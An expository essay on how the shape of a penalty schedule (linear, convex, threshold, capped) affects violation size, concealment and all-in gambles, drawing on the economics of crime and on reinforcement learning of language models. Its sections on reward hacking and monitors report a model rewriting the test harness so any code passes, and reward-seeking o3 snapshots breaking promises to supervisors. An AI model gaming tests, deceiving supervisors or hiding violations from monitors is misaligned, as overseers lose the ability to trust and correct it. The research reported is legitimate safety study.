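# How the shape of a penalty schedule affects hiding, threshold-hugging and all-in gambles

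## Penalty schedules and the ways an agent can respond

A penalty schedule is the rule that sets the penalty for a violation of each size. Examples include speeding fines that rise with the excess speed and sentencing rules that tie months in prison to the value of what a thief took. Developers of AI models also write penalty schedules when they subtract points from a model's training score for breaking a rule. Economic writing on penalties goes back to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century, and much of it asks how high penalties should be and how much to spend on catching people. A schedule's shape matters separately from its height because an agent chooses how far to go as well as whether to offend. A schedule with the wrong shape can be harsh on average and still give the agent an incentive to commit the largest violation possible.

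In the standard model, x is the size of the violation, such as kilometres per hour over the limit or income left off a tax return. The agent gains b(x) from the violation. The authority catches the agent with probability p and then imposes a penalty f(x). The expected penalty is p·f(x), and the agent picks the x that maximizes b(x) − p·f(x).

The modern form of this idea dates from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person offends when the expected utility exceeds that of spending the time on something else. Becker used "crime" broadly, to include tax evasion and traffic violations. The expected utility of an offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence and U converts money into utility. For a risk-neutral person, who treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 the same as a certain loss of $100, this simplifies to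 Y − pf. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey by Polinsky and Shavell (2005), uses the same rule, that a risk-neutral person commits the harmful act if the gain exceeds pf. The version with b(x) also lets the person choose the size of the offence.

### Four shapes

A linear penalty is proportional to the violation, f(x) = kx, where x is the size of the violation and k is the penalty per unit. Under a convex penalty, such as f(x) = kx², each further unit adds more to the penalty than the one before. A threshold penalty is zero for violations up to size T and jumps to F above it. Economists call this jump a notch. In *Buenas notches*, Slemrod (2013) describes notches in tax systems as points where a small change in behaviour causes a discrete change in the tax owed. A capped penalty, f(x) = min(kx, C), rises with the violation until it reaches a maximum of C.

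Real schedules mix these. One mix arises because people cannot pay more than they own. Where the same patrols catch large and small offences alike, Polinsky and Shavell find that the best fine equals the harm divided by p, up to the offender's wealth. The result is a linear penalty with a cap set by wealth rather than by law. AI training also uses mixed schedules. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to finish tasks within a stated budget of steps, tool calls or tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). One of their penalties starts at the budget, grows in proportion to the overspend and stops growing at twice the budget. Another is a pure threshold, under which any run over budget scores −1, however small the excess.

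### A worked example

Let b(x) = 12x − x². The first units of violation are worth the most, and the benefit peaks at 36 when x = 6, so with no penalty the agent picks 6. Now suppose the authority catches half of all violations, so p = 0.5.

With a linear penalty of 8x, the expected penalty is 4x, so the agent maximizes 12x − x² − 4x, or 8x − x². The slope, 8 − 2x, is zero at x = 4.

Under the convex penalty 2x², the expected penalty is x², and the agent maximizes 12x − 2x², which peaks at x = 3. The agent stops there because it weighs how much the next unit of violation would add to the fine. At x = 3 the convex fine rises at a rate of 12 per unit and the linear fine at 8, even though the convex fine is smaller in total, at 18 against 24. The convex fine is the smaller of the two at every violation below 4.

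Suppose instead that a threshold penalty imposes a fine of 40 on any violation above x = 2. Violations up to 2 carry no fine, so the agent goes at least that far. Above 2 the fine is the same whatever the size of the violation, so an agent that crosses the threshold goes to 6. Stopping at 2 yields 20 and going to 6 yields 36 − 20 = 16, so the agent stops at 2. With a general fine F, going to 6 yields 36 − F/2, which exceeds 20 when F is below 32. The agent therefore stops at 2 if the fine is 33 and goes to 6 if it is 31, and no value of F makes it choose anything in between. Weaker detection has the same effect as a lower fine. With the fine still at 40, the agent switches to 6 when p drops below 0.4.

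The last case is the linear penalty 8x capped at 24. The fine reaches the cap at x = 3, and beyond that point the expected penalty stays at 12 while the benefit keeps growing. The agent picks 6, as it would with no penalty, and pays 12 on average. Without the cap, it would stop at 4 and risk a fine of 32. Any cap below 40 moves it to 6, so even a cap of 39, which is higher than that fine, removes the deterrence.

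| Penalty | f(x) | Violation chosen | Benefit | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Linear | 8x | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Convex | 2x² | 3 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Threshold | 40 above x = 2 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Threshold, lower fine | 30 above x = 2 | 6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Capped | 8x, at most 24 | 6 | 36 | 12 | 24 |

These results, including the ranking of the shapes, depend on the chosen functions. With a weaker convex penalty of 0.5x², for instance, the agent would go to 4.8, further than it does under the linear penalty. The reasoning applies more widely than the numbers. Under a linear or convex penalty, the agent responds to the added penalty for one more unit, whereas a threshold or a cap makes it compare two distant options and can cause it to switch abruptly between them.

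### What else an agent can do

Reducing the violation, from 6 to 4 or 3, is the response that penalties exist to produce. There are at least five others.

Bunching is an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold, and it can be seen only in a population. Suppose agents differ in how much they gain, and so in their preferred violation, but their benefit curves are otherwise like the one above. With the penalty of 40 above x = 2, every agent whose preferred violation is between 2 and about 6.5 stops at 2. Agents who prefer a larger violation commit it in full. A chart of their violations would show a spike at 2 and then nothing until about 6.5.

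Concealment is effort or misreporting that lowers p, the chance that a violation is seen, without reducing the violation. The example held p fixed, and the answers change once the agent can lower it. Polinsky and Shavell also mostly treat p and f as independent, but they concede in a footnote that high sanctions may lead people to work harder at avoiding detection. If so, raising f can lower p.

The shape of the penalty determines whether an agent gains by splitting one violation into several smaller ones. Under the convex penalty 2x², one violation of 4 incurs a penalty of 32, while four violations of 1 incur 8 in total. Under the threshold, three violations of 2 add up to 6 and incur no penalty. The linear penalty gives no reason to split. The cap gives a reason to merge, since one violation of 6 incurs a penalty of 24 and two of 3 incur 48 in total. Agents also regroup their actions to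 suit what is being counted in harmless settings. When Lamb and colleagues budgeted steps, several of their trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step under a budget of 10 steps and only 1.5 or 1.6 under a budget of 32. The prompt had advised batching, but agents with the same prompt and no budget in their reward made about one call per step.

An all-in gamble is a large further violation, or a risky bet, by an agent whose penalty can no longer rise. The jump to 6 under the cap is an example of the first kind. An example of the second is a coin toss that either wipes out or doubles the violation of an agent already at x = 3. Under the uncapped linear penalty, the fine is 24 before the toss and averages 24 after it. Under the convex penalty, it rises from 18 to an average of 36. With the cap at 24, it falls from 24 to an average of 12, so the agent can expect to gain from the toss.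 The cap has removed marginal deterrence, the incentive for someone who will offend anyway to choose the smaller offence.

Finally, disclosure depends on a self-report discount, which is a lower penalty for violators who come forward before being caught. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection. The expected fine is $100, so a risk-neutral violator would come forward if offered a $99 settlement, and the discount would hardly weaken deterrence. In the worked example, the agent at x = 4 under the linear penalty would report itself for any charge below 16.

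### How reinforcement learning turns penalties into behaviour

Taxpayers and companies decide how to respond to a penalty, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning changes through a more mechanical process. The model's policy is its learned probability of taking each action in each situation. During training, the model attempts a task, and each attempt, called a rollout, may run over many turns and involve tools. A scoring program or a second model gives the rollout a numerical reward, from which any penalty is subtracted. The training algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable.

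The algorithm needs some standard for what counts as a high score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, that takes the standard from the model's own other attempts. The model tries the same question many times (64 times in that work), and the algorithm computes for each attempt

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Attempts with a positive A become more probable. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if nearly all attempts in a group get the same reward, A is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from them, even if most were wrong. Lamb and colleagues use a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

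When training compares attempts within a group, the shape of the penalty matters a good deal. Take four attempts with violations of 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the benefits from the worked example, 27, 32, 35 and 36, and suppose the scorer penalizes all four. The threshold penalty lowers each reward by 40 and the group mean by 40 as well. The attempts therefore stand −5.5, −0.5, +2.5 and +3.5 from the mean, exactly as they would with no penalty, and training pushes the policy towards 6. The penalty capped at 24 cancels in the same way. The linear penalty 8x leaves rewards of 3, 0, −5 and −12, so training pushes the policy towards the smallest violation. Now add a fifth attempt with a violation of 2, which escapes the threshold penalty. It stands 22 above the new mean and the other four all fall below it, so the threshold penalty now has a strong effect. Lamb and colleagues derive the general result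 for budgets. If every attempt in a group overspends, a fixed penalty cancels however large it is, but a penalty that grows with the overspend still ranks the attempts until it reaches its maximum for all of them.

Many training set-ups also include a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the behaviour of a reference model, usually the model before this round of training. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour, good and bad, and has nothing to do with violations. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04, while Lamb and colleagues dropped it so that only the reward under study shaped the result.

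### Reward hacking and monitors

In a budget experiment the scorer can count the overspend exactly, but often nobody can measure a violation that precisely. Reward hacking means getting high reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so the scoring misses it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give a model coding problems with such a flaw. The model can redefine the function that runs the tests so that any program passes.

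To penalize this, developers need a monitor, which is a classifier or judging model that flags suspected violations during training. Wong and colleagues use two kinds: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and an LLM judge, which is a second language model that reads the answer and scores it from 0 to 10. Both need a cut-off above which a score counts as a violation. They set theirs so that the monitor would flag about 5% of innocent answers in a validation set. The monitor's true positive rate, the share of real violations it flags, corresponds to p.

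The arithmetic is then close to Becker's. For a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, Wong and colleagues put the expected reward of hacking at 0.8 and that of an honest attempt at about 1.25, even though honest attempts succeed only about 35% of the time. The calculation includes false alarms, which reduce the reward for honest work. Polinsky and Shavell have a matching result for courts. If εA is the chance of a mistaken acquittal and εC the chance of a mistaken conviction, a person offends when the gain exceeds (1 − εA − εC)pf, so both kinds of error weaken deterrence. If a monitor replaces the court and checks every attempt, the penalty keeps 80% of its force when the monitor errs 10% of the time in each direction, and none when it is right only half the time. Both calculations assume random errors, but a real monitor's errors have patterns that a policy can learn.

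### Learning a schedule without reading it

People get some of their knowledge of penalties from the written rule, so a driver who has never paid a fine can still slow down because of a sign. That knowledge is patchy, and Polinsky and Shavell stress that behaviour depends on the perceived probability and size of a sanction rather than the actual ones.

A policy usually learns the schedule only from penalties that training applied. A severe penalty for violations of size 10 has no effect on a policy that never tries one, and a violation that the monitor misses earns its reward without a penalty. The prompts in Lamb and colleagues' experiments stated the budget and told the agent to stay strictly within it, but they did not mention the penalty for overspending. Agents whose training reward ignored the budget received the same instructions and often overspent.

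Models that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking are an important exception. Such a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It can therefore respond to a schedule it has only read about, much as the driver responds to the sign, and if the document is wrong, it will respond to the wrong schedule. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents about the grader. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. The copies started from snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during reinforcement learning and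 without safety training. With a late snapshot, the copy that had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%.

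## Theory: why penalties need to keep rising with the offence

The best-known result in the economics of crime leads to a penalty schedule with no slope at all. Becker wrote society's loss from crime as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO,

where O is the number of offences, D is the net harm they do, C is the cost of police and courts, and the last term is the cost of punishing those whom the courts convict. The factor b is about zero for a fine, which only moves money from one person to another, and above one for prison, which costs the public money as well as hurting the prisoner. Suppose offenders are risk-neutral, so that only the product pf matters to them. If the state halves p and doubles f, the number of offences stays the same, and so do the harm and the cost of punishment. The state needs fewer police, though, so L falls. The same reasoning then applies again, and it ends with p close to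 zero and f enormous.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, consider a harmful act that does $1,000 of damage. Catching a quarter of offenders and fining them $4,000 gives an expected fine of $1,000. Catching a tenth and fining them $10,000 gives the same expected fine with much less policing. Raising the fine and catching fewer offenders keeps saving money until the fine reaches the most an offender can pay. Even then, it is worth lowering the chance of being caught a little further, so that the expected fine falls below the harm. The first people to offend as that chance drops gain almost as much as the damage they do, so society loses almost nothing from their offences and still saves on policing.

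Becker showed that this result fails for people who like risk, because a rare, severe penalty deters them less than a frequent, mild one with the same average. He thought real felons liked risk, since early statistical work had found that offences responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. Polinsky and Shavell add an exception for people who dislike risk. For them, a small chance of a $10,000 fine is a burden beyond its average cost, which Becker's formula leaves out. Once the state counts that burden, the best fine is usually below the maximum.

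These exceptions concern the height of the penalty for a single offence. The shape of the schedule becomes a problem when the state applies Becker's argument to each offence separately, because every offence then carries the same maximal penalty. This makes f(x) = F for any violation above zero, a threshold penalty with the threshold at zero. The agent in the worked example, whose benefit peaks at 36 when x = 6, commits no violation if pF exceeds 36 and chooses x = 6 if pF is lower.

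### Stigler's objection

George Stigler objected to this in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970). A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000, and executing people for minor assault leaves no additional penalty to deter murder. In Stigler's words, "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." In a footnote, he uses Becker's formula to show that if the probability of conviction (p) and the punishment (f) are constant, the expected utility of an offence always increases with the amount stolen. Stigler therefore required expected penalties to rise with expected gains, so that a larger offence brings no additional net gain.

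A flat penalty works even less well when offenders can repeat the offence, because each offence adds another chance of conviction. If the chance of conviction is p for one offence, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, a thief who takes $500 on ten occasions has a 65% chance of conviction, while one who takes the same $5,000 in a single theft has a 10% chance. Stigler concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums.

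The objection is much older than Becker's model. Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, warned that if the law punishes two unequal crimes equally, nothing deters people from the greater one when it brings a greater advantage. Jeremy Bentham agreed with Montesquieu and Beccaria that punishments should be proportionate, but complained in *The Rationale of Punishment* that the maxim was "more oracular than instructive". He wanted rules that a legislator could apply, including one that the penalty should give offenders a reason to refrain from each part of the mischief. If the punishment is the same for stealing ten shillings as for stealing five, he argued, the theft of the other five goes unpunished. Similarly, if theft alone carries the same punishment as theft with murder, thieves have a reason to kill, since killing the victim makes the theft easier and detection less likely.

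Bentham also anticipated part of Becker's argument. He calculated that when an offence is worth £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two, the penalty has to be £20. But he did not treat the chance of punishment as something the state could lower to save money. He also pointed out that a legislator who imposes great punishments for small offences has no room left to increase them for large ones.

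### How steeply penalties should rise

An expected fine equal to the harm would create the right marginal deterrence by itself. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter who does $100 of harm with each gallon of waste dumped into a lake. If the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, the polluter expects to pay for the full harm of each extra gallon. The difficulty arises when an offence is so harmful that the state cannot make the expected fine match the harm, or cannot do so cheaply.

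In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992), Shavell finds that how penalties should then rise depends on how enforcement works. If the state can choose a separate chance of detection for each act, the optimal sanctions for different acts are equal, as Becker's argument implies. Say the largest feasible fine is 100 and a thief can commit a small theft that does harm of 10 or a large one that does harm of 40. The state can set both fines at 100 and catch 10% of small thefts and 40% of large ones. The expected fines are then 10 and 40, even though the written penalty is flat.

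Often, though, one patrol or one audit catches large and small offences alike, so any difference in the expected penalty has to come from the fine. In that case, Shavell finds that sanctions may need to rise more steeply with harm than they would if each person could commit only one kind of act. Suppose p is 0.3 for both thefts. The maximal fine of 100 for the large theft gives an expected fine of 30. If nobody could choose between the two, the best fine for the small theft would be 33.3, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm of 10. But with these fines, a thief who would gain 12 from the small theft or 33 from the large one nets 2 from the small theft and 3 from the large one, and so commits the large one. If the state cuts the fine for the small theft to 25, that theft nets 4.5 and the thief switches to it.

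The drawback of the cut is that someone who gains 8 from the small theft, and has no opportunity for the large one, will now steal when the old fine would have deterred them. Polinsky and Shavell explain why some reduction is still worthwhile. The first people drawn into the small theft by a slight cut gain almost as much as the harm they do, so the net loss from them is negligible, while some of those who switch down from the large theft were doing harm well above their gain. This reasoning counts a thief's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler rejected that convention, asking what evidence there was that society places any value on the satisfaction of a murderer.

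Shavell's result also depends on its assumptions. In *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, Wilde (1992) found that the most general form of his model of choice among crimes does not imply that more harmful acts should receive greater sanctions. Special cases of the model do imply this, and comparisons between crimes require joint enforcement costs, meaning that the same spending helps to catch several kinds of offender. *Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution* reaches a firmer conclusion about offences that might cause further harm, such as a robbery in which a bystander could get hurt but the robber can take costly precautions to prevent it. In that model, the fine for the basic offence should stay below the robber's total wealth, even if the basic harm is severe, so that the robber still has more to lose if the worse outcome occurs.

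Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, model people choosing the level of an activity when the state monitors all levels at the same rate. They find that at the low end, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and some very minor acts should be legal. A heavy penalty for small acts would leave less room to punish large ones more severely, which is close to Bentham's point. For more harmful acts, the penalty could rise either faster or slower than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. The theory therefore gives some support to a convex penalty at the bottom of the scale, where acts go from carrying no penalty to carrying a rising one, but it doesn't establish that the penalty should be convex throughout.

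Two objections to graded penalties remain. The state could keep every penalty at the maximum and vary the chance of detection instead, and leniency towards small offences produces more of them. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) responds to both by dropping the usual assumption that an authority can investigate as many people as it planned to. A tax office with a fixed number of inspectors may intend to audit every return with deductions above $100,000, but it can't in a year when unusually many people claim that much. It also saves nothing by investigating small offences less often, since it pays the inspectors either way.

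In Bond and Hagerty's model, two people each choose between no crime, moderate crime and severe crime, and an authority can investigate only one of them. The authority sees a noisy signal of what each has done and investigates whoever looks worse. Suppose the penalty is 100 for either crime, and a person who commits the severe crime while the other stays honest has an 80% chance of being investigated. Honesty by both is stable as long as the severe crime is worth no more than 80 to each of them. If both commit it, each has only a 50% chance of being investigated, so severe crime by both is stable as long as it is worth at least 50 to each. When it is worth between 50 and 80, the same people facing the same penalties can either both stay honest or both commit the severe crime, which Bond and Hagerty call a crime wave.

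Lowering the penalty for moderate crime makes that crime more attractive relative to both severe crime and honesty, so the crime wave and the honest outcome both become harder to sustain. Some reduction always does more good than harm if people would otherwise be in the crime wave, but if they would otherwise be honest, it often does net harm and the flat, maximal penalty is better. The case for grading penalties is therefore strongest where serious offending is already common and investigators are overstretched.

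Penalties can also rise with an offender's record, for reasons unrelated to marginal deterrence. *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2012) models an enforcer who doesn't know how much each person gains from offending. Some people gain more than any feasible penalty could take away, so punishing them costs money without deterring them. If there are enough of them and punishment is expensive relative to the harm, the cheapest policy is to impose no penalty for a first offence and a substantial one for a second. Under other conditions, the cheapest policy is a heavy first penalty and none afterwards.

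### Why penalties stop rising

Every real penalty schedule has a ceiling. An offender's wealth limits fines, lifespan limits prison sentences, and legislatures add other caps, including some on corporate fines. Bentham thought it was a mistake to cap a punishment whenever the profit of the crime could exceed the cap. He cited the Anglo-Saxon laws that set the price of killing a peasant at 200 shillings and of killing the king at thirty-six times as much.

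*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how a party's wealth limits what it can be made to pay. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages for which a court has found it liable. Examples include a driver whose savings and insurance don't cover a victim's injuries, and a company that causes more harm than its assets can cover. Such a party takes too little care, even under a rule that makes it liable for any harm it causes, because it won't pay for all of the harm. Limited liability extends the problem to companies with rich owners, because shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts.

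*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that how much damage the ceiling does depends on the kind of care available. A company with assets of 100 and a 10% risk of an accident that would do harm of 500 has an expected liability of 10, while the expected harm is 50. A safety measure that halves the risk saves society 25 but the company only 5, which weakens the company's incentive to adopt it. A measure that leaves the risk unchanged but cuts the harm from 500 to 200 saves society 30 and the company nothing, because an accident would still take all its assets.

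A threshold can restore some of the lost incentive. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it failed to take the required care. The company in the example can then escape its whole expected liability of 10 by complying, so it would spend up to 10 on either measure, compared with 5 on one and nothing on the other. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest recommend a negligence rule with average compensation if the injurer can affect only the probability of an accident, and with exact compensation if it can affect the size of the harm.

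Another way to get around the ceiling is to penalize the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. A $1 million charge for using the tank deters the owner as much as a $10 million charge after a spill, but the owner may be able to afford only the smaller one. If the offender is an employee with few assets, they suggest fining the employer, or imprisoning the employee if the employer cannot control the employee through pay and the threat of dismissal.

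A cap on liability differs from generally weak enforcement. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, draws this distinction between capped and proportionally reduced liability. If half of all injurers disappear before anyone can sue them, expected liability falls by half at every level of harm, but an injurer who does harm of 200 still expects to pay twice as much as one who does harm of 100. If liability is capped at 100, the second 100 of harm adds no liability. A higher penalty per unit of harm can offset proportional weakness, but under the same cap it only makes the penalty stop rising at a lower level of harm.

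### The all-in gamble

The coin toss in the earlier example was a fair bet, but an agent at the ceiling may gain even from a bet that is bad on average. Take a trader who has broken the rules and lost 24 of an employer's money. The penalty is 1 for each unit lost, up to a cap of 24, so the trader already owes the maximum. A further bet would win 24 with probability 0.3 and lose 40 with probability 0.7. Its expected value is

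0.3 × 24 − 0.7 × 40 = 7.2 − 28 = −20.8.

If the trader declines the bet, the penalty is 24. Winning the bet erases both the original loss and the penalty. Losing it raises the total loss to 64 but leaves the penalty at 24. Taking the bet therefore lowers the expected penalty to 0.7 × 24 = 16.8, which makes the trader better off by 7.2.

An uncapped linear penalty removes the motive for this bet. The penalty after a failed bet is 64, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 64 = 44.8. That is 20.8 more than if the trader declines, which equals the expected loss on the bet. A linear penalty passes gains and losses on to the trader in the same proportion, so a risk-neutral trader accepts only bets that are favourable on average. Under an uncapped convex penalty, which made even the fair coin toss costly, the trader would also refuse some favourable bets.

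For a trader exactly at the cap, the expected gain from a bet is the probability of winning multiplied by the reduction in the penalty, regardless of the size of the possible loss. A bet with a 1% chance of winning 24 and a 99% chance of losing a million would still reduce the expected penalty by 0.24. Unless a larger loss would have some other consequence, such as dismissal, even an extremely risk-averse trader does better by betting, because the penalty is 24 for certain without the bet and either 0 or 24 with it.

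The distortion begins before the trader reaches the cap. Suppose the trader owes 24 and the cap is 30. The chance of winning still saves 7.2 on average, and the chance of losing adds only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the trader takes the bet. The trader declines only if the cap is above about 34.3. After losing, a trader who keeps gambling has to look for larger bets. With a total loss of 64 and the original cap of 24, a win of 24 would leave a loss of 40, which is still over the cap. Only a win of more than 40 would reduce the penalty.

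Economists who study banks and companies call this gambling for resurrection. A company with assets of 90 and debts of 100 has nothing left for its shareholders if it closes today. Suppose it can start a project with a 10% chance of gaining 50 and a 90% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 40. Success would leave the shareholders with 40, so the project is worth 4 to them. The creditors would receive 46 on average, instead of the 90 they would get if the company closed today. Limited liability is the cap here, and insolvency puts the shareholders in the trader's position. Requiring owners to keep a substantial stake of their own in the company, or closing it before that stake is gone, works like raising the trader's cap well above 24.

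### What the theory assumes

These results hold only if people know the penalties and weigh them. Becker denied that this meant perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation", and Bentham insisted that everyone calculates, with more or less accuracy, when the matter is important. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that harsher or more likely punishment reduces crime. But for the shape of a schedule to affect behaviour as predicted, offenders must know both the penalty for the offence they are considering and how much a somewhat larger offence would add to it. Bentham advised legislators to leave out refinements whose benefit would not justify the added complexity of the law. Whether offenders notice the steps in a schedule is an empirical question, which studies of changes in sentencing law can help answer.

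The calculations also mostly hold the chance of detection, p, constant, but the agent's incentives depend on the slope of p·f, not the slope of f alone. Stigler expected the state to pursue large offences more tenaciously and to learn a repeat offender's habits. Both raise p, so the expected penalty can rise even when the written penalty is flat. In Bond and Hagerty's model, p falls for each offender when others offend too. It can also fall with the size of the violation, if a bigger gain pays for better concealment. If each doubling of the violation x halves p, the linear penalty 8x has the same expected value at every size, and the agent has no more reason to stop than under a cap.

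## Theory: when hiding a violation pays

Offenders can reduce their chance of being caught. Drivers, for example, buy radar detectors. Members of price-fixing cartels use private email accounts, unregistered phones and encrypted messages, and European ones often meet in Switzerland, according to *Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013). These precautions take money and effort, which are worth spending only because of the penalty. A larger fine therefore makes an offence less attractive but also gives those who commit it more reason to hide it.

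The law professor Chris Sanchirico argues in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that economists had mostly ignored how penalties encourage hiding, although hiding is a burden on the offender. People who avoid putting things in writing later forget what they agreed. Lying looks effortless, but to survive a competent investigation, a liar has to check the train schedules and sight lines, and visit the witnesses, before the investigators do. Sanchirico counts these burdens as part of the effective penalty, since a dollar spent on avoiding a fine hurts the offender as much as a dollar paid in fines.

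### How much hiding a fine pays for

Suppose hiding effort h cuts the chance of detection from p to p·e^(−h), so that each unit of effort removes about 63% of whatever chance is left. Each unit costs c. An agent who commits a violation with a fine of f then faces a total cost of

p·f·e^(−h) + c·h.

A little more effort lowers the first term at a rate of p·f·e^(−h) and raises the second at a rate of c. The agent keeps adding effort until the two rates are equal, which happens when the remaining expected penalty has fallen to c. Solving for h gives h = ln(pf/c), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the total cost becomes

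c(1 + ln(pf/c)).

If pf is below c to begin with, hiding isn't worth it and the agent simply risks the fine.

Because of the logarithm, large fines cost the agent much less than they would if hiding were impossible. With p = 0.5 and c = 4, a fine of 40 costs the agent 10.4 in total instead of 20, and a fine of 400 costs 19.6 instead of 200. The authority collects an average of 4 in both cases, because the agent hides until the expected penalty falls to c.

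With these numbers, the opening example, in which the benefit is 12x − x² and peaks at x = 6, gives very different results. Under the linear penalty 8x, the expected penalty without hiding is 4x, so the total cost with hiding is 4(1 + ln x). One more unit of violation then adds 4/x to the cost, compared with 4 without hiding, and the agent stops where 12 − 2x = 4/x, at x = 5.65. Under the convex penalty 2x², the expected penalty without hiding is x², so the total cost with hiding is 4(1 + ln(x²/4)). One more unit adds 8/x, and the agent stops at x = 5.24. Under the threshold fine of 40, the agent stayed at 2 without hiding because crossing the line gained 16 and cost 20. With hiding, crossing costs only 10.4, so the agent goes to 6. Under the cap, the agent goes to 6 with or without hiding.

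| Penalty | Violation, no hiding | Violation, with hiding | Hiding effort h | Final chance of detection | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 8x | 4 | 5.65 | 1.73 | 8.9% | 25.0 |
| Convex, 2x² | 3 | 5.24 | 1.92 | 7.3% | 23.7 |
| Threshold, 40 above x = 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.61 | 10% | 25.6 |
| Capped, 8x up to 24 | 6 | 6 | 1.10 | 16.7% | 27.6 |

The convex penalty produces the smallest violation but the most hiding. The capped penalty produces the least hiding, but the violation is as large as it would be with no penalty.

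Hiding effort depends on the height of the fine at the violation the agent chooses, so a convex penalty doesn't by itself cause hiding. The convex fine happens to be the highest there, at about 55. A convex penalty of 0.5x², a quarter as high, leads to the same violation of 5.24 but a hiding effort of only 0.54, less than under the cap. The violation is the same because, for an agent who hides, one more unit of violation adds c·f′(x)/f(x) to the total cost, where f′(x) is the rate at which the fine rises. This amount depends only on the fine's percentage growth, which doesn't change when the whole schedule is multiplied by a constant.

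Doubling the linear fine to 16x leaves the violation at 5.65 and only adds 0.69 to the hiding effort. A high enough fine makes the agent stop offending altogether, but for this agent the linear fine would have to be about 500 times as high. The threshold penalty deters the agent more easily. A fine of about 161 is enough to send the agent back to 2, where there is nothing to hide, although any fine above 32 would have been enough if hiding were impossible. Between 32 and 161, raising the fine only leads to more hiding.

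These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that a large violation costs no more to hide than a small one. If each unit of effort instead costs 1 for every unit of violation, the total cost under the linear penalty is 2.39x, the agent chooses 4.8, and doubling the fine lowers that to about 4.5. The second is that enough effort can bring the chance of detection arbitrarily close to zero. If hiding can't reduce it below 25%, the agent under the linear penalty hides down to that floor and chooses 5, and doubling the fine lowers the violation to 4. Fines lead to concealment instead of compliance when hiding costs little, can bring the chance of detection close to zero, and doesn't get harder as the violation grows. Moving money through a chain of shell companies may come close to meeting these conditions, since the same chain can carry a large sum or a small one, but hiding a factory's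 waste probably doesn't.

### Can a higher fine increase crime?

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, argued that the cost of hiding weakens Becker's case for maximal fines. If offenders waste resources on escaping a fine, it isn't the costless transfer Becker assumed, so the best fine may be below the maximum.

The strength of this objection depends on how hiding works. The earlier example compared a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. A precaution that cuts the chance of detection by 5 percentage points saves the offender $200 in expected fines under the first policy and $500 under the second, so the high fine leads to more hiding. But a precaution that halves the chance saves $500 under both. The exponential formula above is proportional in this way, so Becker's argument still holds under it. Langlais (2006), in *Detection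 avoidance and deterrence*, extends Malik's model and finds a related condition: the maximal fine is still best if offenders' hiding responds more to how often the state punishes than to how severely. He also finds that, even then, a more repressive policy can lead to fewer arrests and more crimes.

That last possibility can't occur for a simple yes-or-no offence with a fixed enforcement effort, because a bigger fine makes the offence a worse deal however much the offender hides. It can occur when the offender chooses the size of the offence. Suppose the linear penalty gains a surcharge of 24 for any violation at all, so that the fine is 8x + 24. Without hiding, the agent would still choose 4. With hiding, the violation rises from 5.65 to 5.77 and the hiding effort from 1.73 to 2.17. The surcharge makes the fine larger but not steeper, so in percentage terms the fine grows more slowly with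 x.

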